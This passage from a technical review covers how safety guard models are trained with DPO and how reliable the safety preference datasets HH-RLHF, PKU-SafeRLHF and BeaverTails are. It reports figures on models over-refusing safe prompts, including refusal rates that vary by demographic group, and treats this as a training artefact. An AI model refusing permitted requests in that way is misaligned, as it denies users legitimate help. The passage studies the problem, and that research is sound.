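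- GuardTrace-VL, by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, checks models that reason about images. It reads the reasoning as well as the answer, since a model may work out how to bypass the lock on an electrical distribution box and then advise the user to call a professional.
- DT-Guard, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, learns from written reasoning but outputs only labels when in use. It names the user's intent, then the category of risk, then the safety verdict.

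All three use DPO only for difficult cases. To build GuardReasoner, Liu, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning for about 127,000 examples, giving it the label for each, and fine-tuned models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the result. Each model then judged every training example several times, with some randomness. If its outputs included both right and wrong verdicts, the example counted as hard, and one right output and one wrong output became the chosen and rejected responses. Three further models, trained on different parts of the data, found more hard examples. The final sets held between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs.

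Harder examples also count for more in the loss. The weight of a pair is

$$\alpha = 1 + \mathrm{Norm}(k_{\mathrm{incorr}} - k_{\mathrm{corr}},\, \gamma)$$

where the two *k*s count the wrong and right outputs, and the normalisation squeezes their difference into the range from −γ to γ. With γ at 0.2, as in the experiments, the weight runs from 0.8 for examples the model mostly gets right to 1.2 for those it mostly gets wrong. The hardest pair therefore counts at most one and a half times as much as the easiest. The ablations include no run without these weights, so their contribution is unknown.

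DT-Guard's training sorts examples by how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judges them correctly in three attempts. Examples it judges correctly every time are dropped. Examples it never judges correctly go to a further round of supervised training on correct reasoning, because the model has produced no response that could be used as the chosen one. Examples it judges correctly once or twice are used for DPO. Liu, Miao and colleagues argue that the model can already judge these cases and only needs to do so consistently.

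Xiang and colleagues looked for disagreement between models instead. Three vision-language models analysed each example and labelled it safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The researchers used the 4,625 unanimous examples for supervised training and made DPO pairs from another 4,950 with a two-to-one vote. In each pair, the chosen response was an analysis from the majority and the rejected response was the minority's analysis.

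A second round of DPO used 1,013 pairs. In 726 of them, the trained model still preferred a judgement that a larger model, used to resolve the disagreement, labelled wrong. The other 287 came from examples on which all three votes had differed, so human experts picked a right and a wrong analysis for each. The model from the first round was the new reference model.

### How much DPO adds

All three teams report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags). Missed harms and false alarms both lower the score, but a guard model that flags everything still scores 67% if half the items are harmful.

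The table gives average F1 before and after each DPO stage. The GuardTrace-VL figures weight its four test sets by size.

| Guard model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 1B | 81.0 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 81.9 | 82.6 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 83.3 | 84.0 | 0.7 |
| GuardTrace-VL 3B, first round | 90.7 | 92.1 | 1.4 |
| GuardTrace-VL 3B, second round | 92.1 | 93.1 | 1.0 |
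| DT-Guard 4B | 86.4 | 87.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised training did far more than DPO in two of the three cases. It raised GuardTrace-VL's score from 47.7% to 90.7%. After supervised training with written reasoning, the GuardReasoner models scored 6 to 16 points higher than similar models trained only on labels from the same datasets. The top of that range overstates the method's benefit, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the labels of just one dataset was only 4.5 points behind. DT-Guard is the exception. Its DPO stage gained more than any of its supervised refinements, although the supervised model it started from already scored 85.1%.

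Gains this small could partly be noise. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study of guard models, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured how much F1 varied. The standard deviation was usually below half a point when the same model judged the same items again, and about half a point when they retrained a model on different random samples of 5,000 examples. Given this variation, a gain of 1.4 points is probably real and a gain of 0.7 is less certain, though GuardReasoner improved at all three model sizes.

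Some scores also fell during training, which the averages don't show. DPO made the smallest GuardReasoner better at recognising refusals (from 86.0% to 89.0%) but worse at recognising harmful prompts (from 78.6% to 77.2%). DT-Guard's F1 on XSTest prompts, the test most relevant to over-refusal, rose from 86.7% to 92.9% with DPO. But it had been 93.6% before the supervised round on the hardest examples, so DPO mostly reversed the drop from that round.

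It's also unclear whether the gains come from comparing two judgements or from extra training on hard cases. GuardReasoner's DPO stage also includes the supervised loss, with a weight of 2, to keep the model from collapsing. Sreedhar and colleagues used no preference pairs. They had a guard model judge each training example four times, added extra copies of those it got right two or three times, and ran a second round of supervised training. F1 rose from 84.1% to 84.8%, about the same gain as DPO gave the GuardReasoner model of the same size. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the overall score, and they didn't try DPO. None of the four studies compares DPO with equally long supervised training on the same hard cases, a comparison that would settle the question.

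### Why a judgement makes a cleaner pair

DPO should still be more reliable on judgements than on ordinary answers. Each pair of judgements contains one verdict that matches the label and one that doesn't, so the chosen response can't merely be the better of two bad ones, as it can be when people compare two harmful answers.

Pairing correct judgements with incorrect ones also removes examples from training once the model has mastered them. A chat model that learns to refuse produces more and more pairs of two refusals, but a guard model that always judges an example correctly produces no wrong output to pair. Sreedhar and colleagues' model was right all four times on 85% of its training examples, leaving a small set that it still got wrong at least once.

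Likelihood displacement should also matter less, at least for the verdict itself. A guard model chooses between two or three verdicts, so most of the probability that the wrong one loses has to go to the right one. The reasoning before the verdict can be worded in many ways, so the probability that a rejected analysis loses can go to text other than the preferred one. Two analyses of the same request also tend to share much of their wording, and similar responses are most prone to displacement. This may be one reason why Liu, Gao and colleagues needed the supervised loss.

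However, a right verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning was right. With only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses will be correct about half the time. GuardReasoner's training picks the chosen response by its verdict, so it can reward poor reasoning that happened to reach the right one. This is a problem if the guard model is meant to explain its decisions to human reviewers.

### When the label is wrong

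The more serious objection is that the label may be wrong, which reverses the pair, so that DPO trains the model towards the wrong judgement and an argument for it. Label noise affects every method that relies on labels, but selecting hard cases can increase the share of mislabelled examples, because a model that judges a mislabelled example correctly appears to have failed, and the example then counts as hard.

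Label errors are a reason to build DPO pairs from examples that a guard model gets right only sometimes, rather than from those it never gets right. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that, whether or not the label is right, the model consistently reaches the true verdict on 90% of examples, consistently misses it on 4% and wavers on 6%. Its verdict will never match the label on about 74 examples, and 36 of those will be mislabelled. Of the 60 examples on which it wavers, only two or three will be mislabelled, although real label errors probably cluster in ambiguous cases, which would raise that number.

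DT-Guard's supervised round trains on the examples that the model never gets right, some of which may be mislabelled. Sreedhar and colleagues left such examples out of their extra training because they wanted to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones. DT-Guard's XSTest score fell after the supervised round, which is consistent with some of the labels being wrong, although its average F1 rose by 0.4 points.

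Liu, Miao and colleagues cleaned their labels beforehand by having a language model, GLM-5.1, relabel 1.9 million examples. They kept the examples on which it agreed with the original label. When it disagreed, it labelled the example three more times. Human experts reviewed the cases in which all three attempts supported a new label, and the mixed cases became "borderline". This procedure kept 58% of the examples, but it can't catch an error that GLM-5.1 shares with the original label.

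The votes behind GuardTrace-VL have a similar weakness. On 150 random test examples, the majority verdict matched the human experts' verdict 95.3% of the time. But the first round of DPO used only split votes, on which the majority is presumably less reliable. On the hardest cases, the experts' agreement with one another scored 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Errors in the test labels can change a model's measured score more than DPO does. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three people to recheck cases where GuardReasoner had disagreed with the benchmark labels. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%, about twelve times the gain from DPO on the same task. The procedure favoured GuardReasoner, since the reviewers looked at its apparent mistakes and could read its explanations. But the F1 of GPT-4o, prompted to reason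 step by step, also rose, from 78.0% to 81.3%, so some of the original labels were probably wrong.

Other disputed labels depend on which rules apply. A game may allow slurs that a customer service line forbids, and a law firm may need graphic descriptions of violence. A stated judgement has a clearer advantage in these cases. When Sreedhar and colleagues gave guard models custom policies at the time of use, a model trained to reason scored 87.8%, compared with 84.5% for one trained on labels alone. Shortening the reasoning in the training data to one sentence reduced the score to 85.4%, although it had made no difference on the standard safety tests.

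## Do the standard preference datasets mark the safe response?

Many DPO experiments take their pairs from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF and treat the chosen response as the safe one. Two audits suggest that this is often a mistake, because the safer of two responses can still be harmful. How often this happens is less certain, because the audits used different samples and counted harm differently.

### Reading HH-RLHF by hand

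In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random tenth of the harmlessness conversations in HH-RLHF, about 4,200. Each ended with the response a crowdworker had chosen as the less harmful of two. They sorted the conversations into three groups.

| Category | Share | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused on safety grounds, or explained why the subject was harmful | Calls a hostile question about old people unfair and offers to talk about it |
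| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Wrote nonsense, misunderstood, repeated the question or asked for more information | Answers a request for perverse words with an empty placeholder |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities | Tells a user who wants to hire someone illegally where to buy a slave |

A crowdworker who preferred a harmful response may still have chosen the better one of the pair. In one pair with no acceptable option, a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick from instead, and the rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted only the chosen responses, so their figures don't show how often the rejected one was worse.

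Preferring an unhelpful, nonsensical response to a toxic one is reasonable, but a model trained on many such pairs may learn to fail at the task instead of refusing it.

The totals are more reliable than the individual judgements. When the team classified 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate, although the shares barely changed. Two features of the method may also have inflated the harmful share. Some crowdworkers asked harmless questions, such as what the model would write in alphabet soup, and none of the three categories clearly fits a good answer to these. Many conversations had several turns, and Bai and colleagues had continued each one from the more harmful reply. If the annotators judged whole conversations, they may have counted some as harmful because of an earlier turn, whereas DPO trains only on the last reply.

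BeaverTails has a similar problem. Chehbouni and colleagues report that the dataset's own annotators labelled 45% of its preferred responses as harmful. Developers can at least find these cases using the safety labels, which HH-RLHF lacks.

### What models learned from HH-RLHF

To measure the effect on training, Chehbouni and colleagues used three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then ran DPO for two passes over the pairs with beta at 0.1. They compared three training sets: the helpfulness comparisons alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows the percentage of XSTest prompts that each model refused.

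| Model | Helpfulness only: safe prompts | Helpfulness only: unsafe prompts | Full dataset: safe prompts | Full dataset: unsafe prompts | No identity terms: safe prompts | No identity terms: unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 | 0.1 | 33.7 | 61.2 | 23.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 16.0 | 44.2 | 17.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 62.5 | 21.4 | 59.3 |

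Adding the harmlessness comparisons made all three models refuse far more prompts, both unsafe and safe. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model fails to understand a question. After training on the full dataset, Pythia answered a question about ending a contract by apologising and asking the user to rephrase it. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after the same training, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Some of both the measured safety and the measured over-refusal is therefore probably imitation of the failed replies in the data.

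Training on the full dataset made the models less toxic. GPT-2 trained on helpfulness data alone produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of toxic prompts, compared with 16% when trained on the full dataset. The harmful chosen responses did not make the comparisons useless, although a model that apologises for not understanding would also score well on this test.

Over-refusal varied widely across demographic groups. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

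This pattern roughly follows the training data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness conversations, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness ones. A model can therefore learn to associate some groups with requests it should refuse. Removing the pairs with identity terms, about 4% of the training set, reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. But it also reduced refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts in all three models, and Pythia's overall over-refusal rose slightly, so the identity terms explain only part of the over-refusal. The experiments can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the supervised stage, which trained the models directly on the same flawed chosen responses.

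### Filtering two datasets with a judge model

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify both responses as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The classification policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%). They released these pairs as PiKacHHU and used them to test Staged-Competence.

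They describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but their own figures contradict this. The judge found 17.8% of the chosen responses safe, and 16.0% of the pairs passed the filter, so the other 1.8% of pairs must have had two safe responses. Only 2.1% of the rejected responses were safe, so just 0.3% of the pairs can be inverted, with an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. The same arithmetic works for HH-RLHF.

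| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | HH-RLHF pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the chosen response was the safe one about 98% of the time, so the labels are not inverted. Most of the other pairs contain two unsafe responses, and the label marks the less harmful one. That label is correct as a comparison, but it does not mean the chosen response is safe.

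The breakdown also indicates that Kumar and colleagues must have used PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness ranking rather than its separate helpfulness ranking. People often find a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal, so under the helpfulness ranking the unsafe response would have won many more of the mixed pairs. Their description of the chosen response as the "safer" one also suggests they used the harmlessness ranking. Using the wrong column therefore does not explain the unsafe chosen responses.

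In the pair given to illustrate the problem, a user wants to hide a licence plate and take free petrol. The chosen response discusses where to hide the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. The order looks wrong, but by the judge's classifications only about 140 of the 43,452 pairs had this fault.

The way Ji and colleagues built PKU-SafeRLHF helps explain why so many pairs have two unsafe responses. They wanted prompts that ranged from minor to severe harm in each category, and had language models write most of them. Instead of chat models, they used base Llama models fine-tuned on general instructions to generate the responses. A model that hasn't learned to refuse may answer a harmful request harmfully every time, so often neither response in a pair is safe.

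### Does the 82.2% figure hold for the whole dataset?

GPT-4o-mini classified about 90% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses, chosen and rejected combined, as unsafe. The original annotators seem to have labelled far fewer as unsafe. When Ji and colleagues tested guard models, Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the safe ones, and 87% of its flags were correct. These figures are consistent only if about 45% of the items were unsafe. If 90% had been unsafe, about 99% of Llama Guard 2's flags would have been correct.

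The gap may exist because Ji and colleagues deliberately balanced their test set, because the pairs that Kumar and colleagues used were more harmful than average, or because GPT-4o-mini was stricter than the annotators. Excessive strictness seems the least likely reason. On 200 model responses that Kumar and colleagues also labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini matched their labels 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were failures to detect harm. But those responses did not come from the preference datasets. The 82.2% figure is good evidence that many chosen responses are unsafe, but weak evidence about the exact share in the full dataset.

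### Safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF

The 87.2% figure for HH-RLHF is more misleading because the sample included ordinary helpfulness comparisons. Kumar and colleagues used 49,388 single-turn comparisons, but Chehbouni and colleagues report only 44,849 in the whole harmlessness portion, including those from longer conversations. At least 4,539 of the sampled pairs must therefore have come from the helpfulness portion, and probably many more, since a large share of harmlessness conversations have several turns.

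The helpfulness conversations cover subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, so both responses are usually safe. A crowdworker who rejects the worse of two recipes has labelled the pair correctly. Discarding such pairs also removes examples of answering harmless requests, and those examples might help prevent over-refusal.

Some of the safe rejected responses do reveal a fault. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harm, so the pair probably comes from the harmlessness portion. Neither response gives the address, so a judge could reasonably classify both as safe, and separate safety labels would not show the problem. DPO would still train the model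 to prefer apparent compliance to refusal.

### Why the audits disagree about chosen responses

Chehbouni and colleagues found that 43.7% of the chosen responses were harmful, compared with 6.6% in the HH-RLHF pairs that Kumar and colleagues filtered. A different mix of harmlessness and helpfulness conversations could explain the whole difference. If 43.7% of the chosen harmlessness responses were harmful and none of the helpfulness ones were, a sample with 15% harmlessness pairs would have an overall rate of 6.6%. The published breakdown doesn't separate the two types, so the actual mix is unclear.

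Other differences would also lower the second figure. Single-turn conversations have no earlier harmful reply that could influence the next reply or the annotator's judgement. GPT-4o-mini tends to miss harm, at least on model responses. Its policy also listed four areas of harm, so the crowdworkers' provocations involving theft, privacy violations and harmful pranks might not all have counted.

Failed replies don't explain the disagreement, because neither audit counts them as harmful, but they limit what filtering can achieve. About four in five of the chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues did not consider harmful were failures to answer. A filter that checks only for safety would keep such a reply whenever the rejected response was unsafe. Some of the 3,969 HH-RLHF pairs in PiKacHHU may therefore still teach a model to misunderstand harmful requests. If so, the damage was limited,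 since the models trained on PiKacHHU refused very few harmless XSTest prompts.

Kumar and colleagues compared training methods on the cleaned pairs, so their results don't show how much the filter helped. Alami and colleagues' results with PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that relative labels can work well without it. The filter also discarded about 1,050 mixed pairs in which the unsafe response was chosen. SafeDPO's swap rule would have kept them with the order reversed, making the cleaned dataset about a tenth larger.

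### Deriving labels from recorded attributes

An auditor who disagrees with a preference label usually can't tell whether the annotator misread the request, misread a response or applied a different standard. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes Symbolic Preference Labeling, which stores the intermediate decisions behind each label. A language model describes the prompt and the responses, and fixed rules turn the descriptions into a label.

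The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigns six attributes to the prompt: its topic, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing (three separate attributes), whether it asks for a specific method, and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. Four more attributes describe each response: whether it refuses, gives substantive information, adds caveats or points to sources of help. Eight handwritten rules then determine the verdict on each response. The table shows the main rules.

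| Request | If the response refuses | If it gives substantive information |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic with one of the three framings, no method or steps | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, no framing, no method or steps | Usually no verdict | No verdict |
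| Topic outside the scheme | No verdict | No verdict |

A response that neither refuses nor gives information counts as partial compliance. Under a separate rule, refusals that direct people who mention self-harm to sources of help usually count as justified.

The verdicts are ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict becomes the chosen response. If the verdicts are equal, or if either response has none, the pair gets no label. For a question about killing garden weeds, an explanation is preferred to a refusal because the topic is benign. For a request to break into a neighbour's email account, the refusal is preferred because the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method.

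Lyu and Rahmani used an automated solver to check all 25 pairs of rules that give different verdicts, and showed that both rules in a pair can never apply to the same response. The rules still give no verdict for 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes. A plain question about why people take heroin could be one of these cases, because the topic is sensitive but the user neither asks for a method nor gives an educational reason.

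The method assigns prompt attributes once, from the prompt alone, and reuses them for both responses. In an earlier version, Llama received the prompt with one response at a time, and in 291 of 481 pairs it gave the same prompt different attributes depending on which response came with it. A judge model that scores responses separately could make the same mistake without leaving a record. Sharing the prompt attributes, which also required a new call to Llama, reversed 65 of the 465 final labels.

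### Training on the derived labels

Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B, which already refused many requests, on these 465 pairs. They repeated the training with five random seeds and measured refusals on 1,319 harmless and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench. As a control, they trained the model on the same pairs with the earlier labels.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Toxic prompts refused (%) |
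|---|---|---|
| None | 45.19 | 86.11 |
| DPO with the earlier labels | 43.81 | 84.74 |
| DPO with shared prompt attributes | 40.82 | 84.98 |

After training on the new labels, the model refused about 58 fewer harmless prompts and 7 fewer toxic ones than before. Training on the earlier labels produced only about a third of the reduction for harmless prompts, although just 14% of the labels differed. A few dozen labels can therefore noticeably affect a model's behaviour. The two sets of labels produced no detectable difference in refusals of toxic prompts.

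Lower over-refusal doesn't prove that the new labels are more accurate. In most of the 465 pairs, a helpful answer was marked as better than an unjustified refusal, so training on them should reduce refusals. A program detected refusals by searching the start of each response for typical refusal wording, so when a model didn't refuse a toxic prompt, the measurement did not distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative. Results varied little across seeds, but that variation doesn't reflect uncertainty about the choice of pairs or the test.

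In another experiment, the researchers asked the same Llama model to judge responses directly, using short descriptions of the rules. Its preferences differed from the derived labels on 93 of 443 pairs. Models trained on the direct judge's labels refused 45.58% of harmless prompts, compared with 40.47% for those trained on the derived labels. Recorded attributes did better in this comparison, but the pairs were selected for the rule-based method, so it isn't a general test of the two approaches.

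### What the records can verify

Anyone with the stored attributes and rules can recompute the labels without calling the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels this way, which confirms that the method applied its rules consistently. If Llama had classified the weed question as being about violence because of the word "kill", the rules would have preferred a refusal, and recomputing the label would have reproduced the mistake. A reviewer could still find the error by checking the stored attributes, which would show the wrong topic.

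To check the attributes themselves, six raters annotated 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's attributes with the most common human answer. Llama matched it 94% of the time on whether the user wanted a specific method, but only 76% on whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. All 43 errors on the second question were false positives. On a sensitive topic, such an error can make the rules treat a harmless question as one to refuse, which would train the model to over-refuse.

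For eight prompts, Llama refused or offered support instead of producing usable attributes. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the test set marked as harmful requests about self-harm, a subject where errors could be especially dangerous. The raters did not check the response attributes. Lyu and Rahmani also replaced Llama's prompt attributes with those from two other language models, which reversed 46 of the 465 labels with one model and 40 with the other.

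Even correct attributes can lead to a bad label if the rules are poor. The attribute for substantive information doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from safe advice. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account, and the model doesn't explicitly refuse but explains how to report a suspected hack. Under the rules, this response would count as harmful compliance and rank below a flat refusal. A person could see from the record which rule was responsible, but would still have to decide whether that rule was right.

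## Do people's comparisons track safety?

Most preference datasets record which response someone picked, but not why. One way to test those picks is to check whether different people make the same ones. Two people guessing between two options would agree half the time. For the larger release of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues collected an average of 3.34 annotations per question-answer pair. Crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which response was less harmful and 62.39% on which was more helpful.

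### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every item has one right answer and that two annotators, working independently, each find it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *A* is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

if the annotators do better than chance. An agreement rate of 81.68% implies that each annotator labels about 90% of responses correctly. At 60.91%, accuracy is about 73%, so more than a quarter of the harmlessness comparisons would be the wrong way round.

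BeaverTails doesn't fully meet these assumptions. Its crowdworkers passed the same test and followed the same guidelines, so they probably made some of the same mistakes, which would raise agreement but not accuracy. Some pairs may also have no right answer because both responses are equally harmful. Annotators were told that completely equal answers were very rare and that they should use their best judgement when two were hard to separate, so near-ties presumably entered the data as ordinary preferences.

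Accuracy also varies between pairs. If everyone got the clearest 22% of pairs right and guessed on the other 78%, the agreement rate would again be 61%, but average accuracy would be 61% instead of 73%. Something like this may have happened, because annotators saw each response's safety label before ranking and had to place safe responses above unsafe ones. This rule fixed the order of every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from pairs where both responses were safe or both were unsafe, unless annotators were working from different labels.

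The implied accuracies of 90% and 73% are only a rough guide, because Ji and colleagues don't give the formula behind their agreement rates. If they counted agreement only when three annotators all gave the same answer, the implied accuracies would be 93% and 85%. Annotators also ranked several responses at a time. If agreement meant putting three responses in exactly the same order, annotators who guessed would agree one time in six, and an agreement rate of 61% would be fairly good.

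The gap also doesn't prove that people are generally better at labelling than at comparing. Blatantly harmful responses are easy to label, but choosing the milder of two can be hard. Labels are much less consistent on contested material. *DisaBench* (2026) measures harms to disabled people, and its four raters' agreement on whether a response was harmful averaged only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters differed on how severe the harms were but ranked the categories of harm almost identically. When annotators relabelled prompts for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of the safe-or-unsafe labels changed, although these prompts were borderline cases that a guard model had misclassified.

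### Clinicians who rated what they chose

A more direct test is to ask the same person for both a comparison and a safety rating. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers by 13 language models to medical questions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures.

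Both answers had harmlessness scores in 5,162 of the comparisons. The chosen answer scored better than the rejected one in 54.0% of these, the same in 42.0% and worse in 4.0%. Where the scores differed, the clinician had chosen the safer answer about 93% of the time.

| Criterion | Chosen answer worse (%) | Tied (%) | Chosen answer better (%) | Chosen answer better, ties excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
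| Harmlessness | 4.0 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 93 |
| Accuracy | 2.1 | 36.9 | 61.0 | 97 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0 | 41.3 | 54.7 | 93 |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 96 |

In these comparisons, the two answers were far more often tied on safety than ranked the wrong way round. The DPO loss weights both kinds of pair equally, but a reversed pair trains the model towards the more harmful answer, while a tied pair trains it towards whatever else made the clinician choose. Ties between two harmful answers are the most worrying, but Elhassan and colleagues don't report how many there were.

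The 93% is probably too high, because the same clinician gave both judgements and may have scored an answer they liked generously on everything. Ratings from a second clinician would be a stricter test.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from features of the answers. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551 on a measure of fit where higher is better, and differences in length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. They conclude that surface features influence clinicians slightly more than safety does. But all the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups of features largely explain the same choices. Completeness can also affect safety in medicine, since an answer that omits a warning sign may be dangerous.

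The paper's case against ranking models by preference is weaker than its evidence on individual pairs. It contrasts the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, which received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, with the "more conservative" Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received one in 7.2% but was the second most preferred. The models also answered different sets of cases, some of which included hard-to-read heart traces. The paper is also inconsistent. Its main table lists 12 models instead of 13, and none has a negative average for harmlessness, although the text says that some of the most preferred models do. One figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the numbers in the table produce one of about −0.06.

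The results for individual pairs avoid the problem of unequal cases, since both answers in a pair respond to the same question. However, Elhassan and colleagues did not train a model on the comparisons, so the effect on DPO is an inference. They did recalculate the ranking after reversing every choice in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, which resembles SafeDPO's swap rule. Reversing choices this way would correct at most about 6% of the comparisons with full ratings and leave ties unchanged.

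### Voters who prefer the harmful reply

Unlike clinicians, who have professional reasons to care about harm, the public may not care about it, especially when nobody asks them to judge safety. *EvalTree* (2025) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. In pairs where an OpenAI moderation tool had flagged only one reply as toxic, voters preferred the flagged reply 50.89% of the time and the other reply 28.02% of the time, and declared a tie in the rest, so the flagged reply won almost two thirds of the pairs that had a winner.

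The non-toxic reply was often a refusal, so many of these voters may simply have wanted an answer. Their votes reflect what they liked, which is a poor guide to what is safe. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that general arena votes did not favour less harmful responses, unlike the other preference datasets it studied. A developer who trains on such votes without separate safety labels is likely to make a model less safe, as DPO on helpfulness comparisons did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

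### People who disagree with themselves

Even an annotator who tries to judge harm may have no settled opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no views on, or formed a view on the spot based on how the question was worded. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are stable before deciding how to combine them.

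Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored models' replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people scored how harmful 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity model to find cases where the same person had scored two very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found that 19.9% of the 683 pairs from PRISM and 35.7% of the 673 from PluriHarms were inconsistent.

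Some people gave different scores to the same text. One annotator scored a model's friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 of these inconsistent cases in PRISM and classified 57% of them as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real preference. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases.

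The test of wording used seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts. In three pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of responses scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, and only 7.9% of responses rated the less harmful prompt as worse by more than 15 points.

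That last result is mildly encouraging for comparisons, which don't depend on a consistent scale. Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores for single items, not comparisons, so their evidence counts against safety ratings at least as much as against comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging aesthetic quality, an unrelated task, agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. Some experts gave the highest or lowest possible score to 10% of items and others to 81%.

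Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators' inconsistency is not random. Random inconsistency would matter less, because errors in opposite directions would cancel. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

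The scale itself could explain part of this pattern. An annotator who scored every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and have the highest possible average, so a filter for consistency may favour people who call everything harmful. Preference pairs built from their judgements could encourage over-refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves the models trained on their answers. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

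### Disagreement between people who mean it

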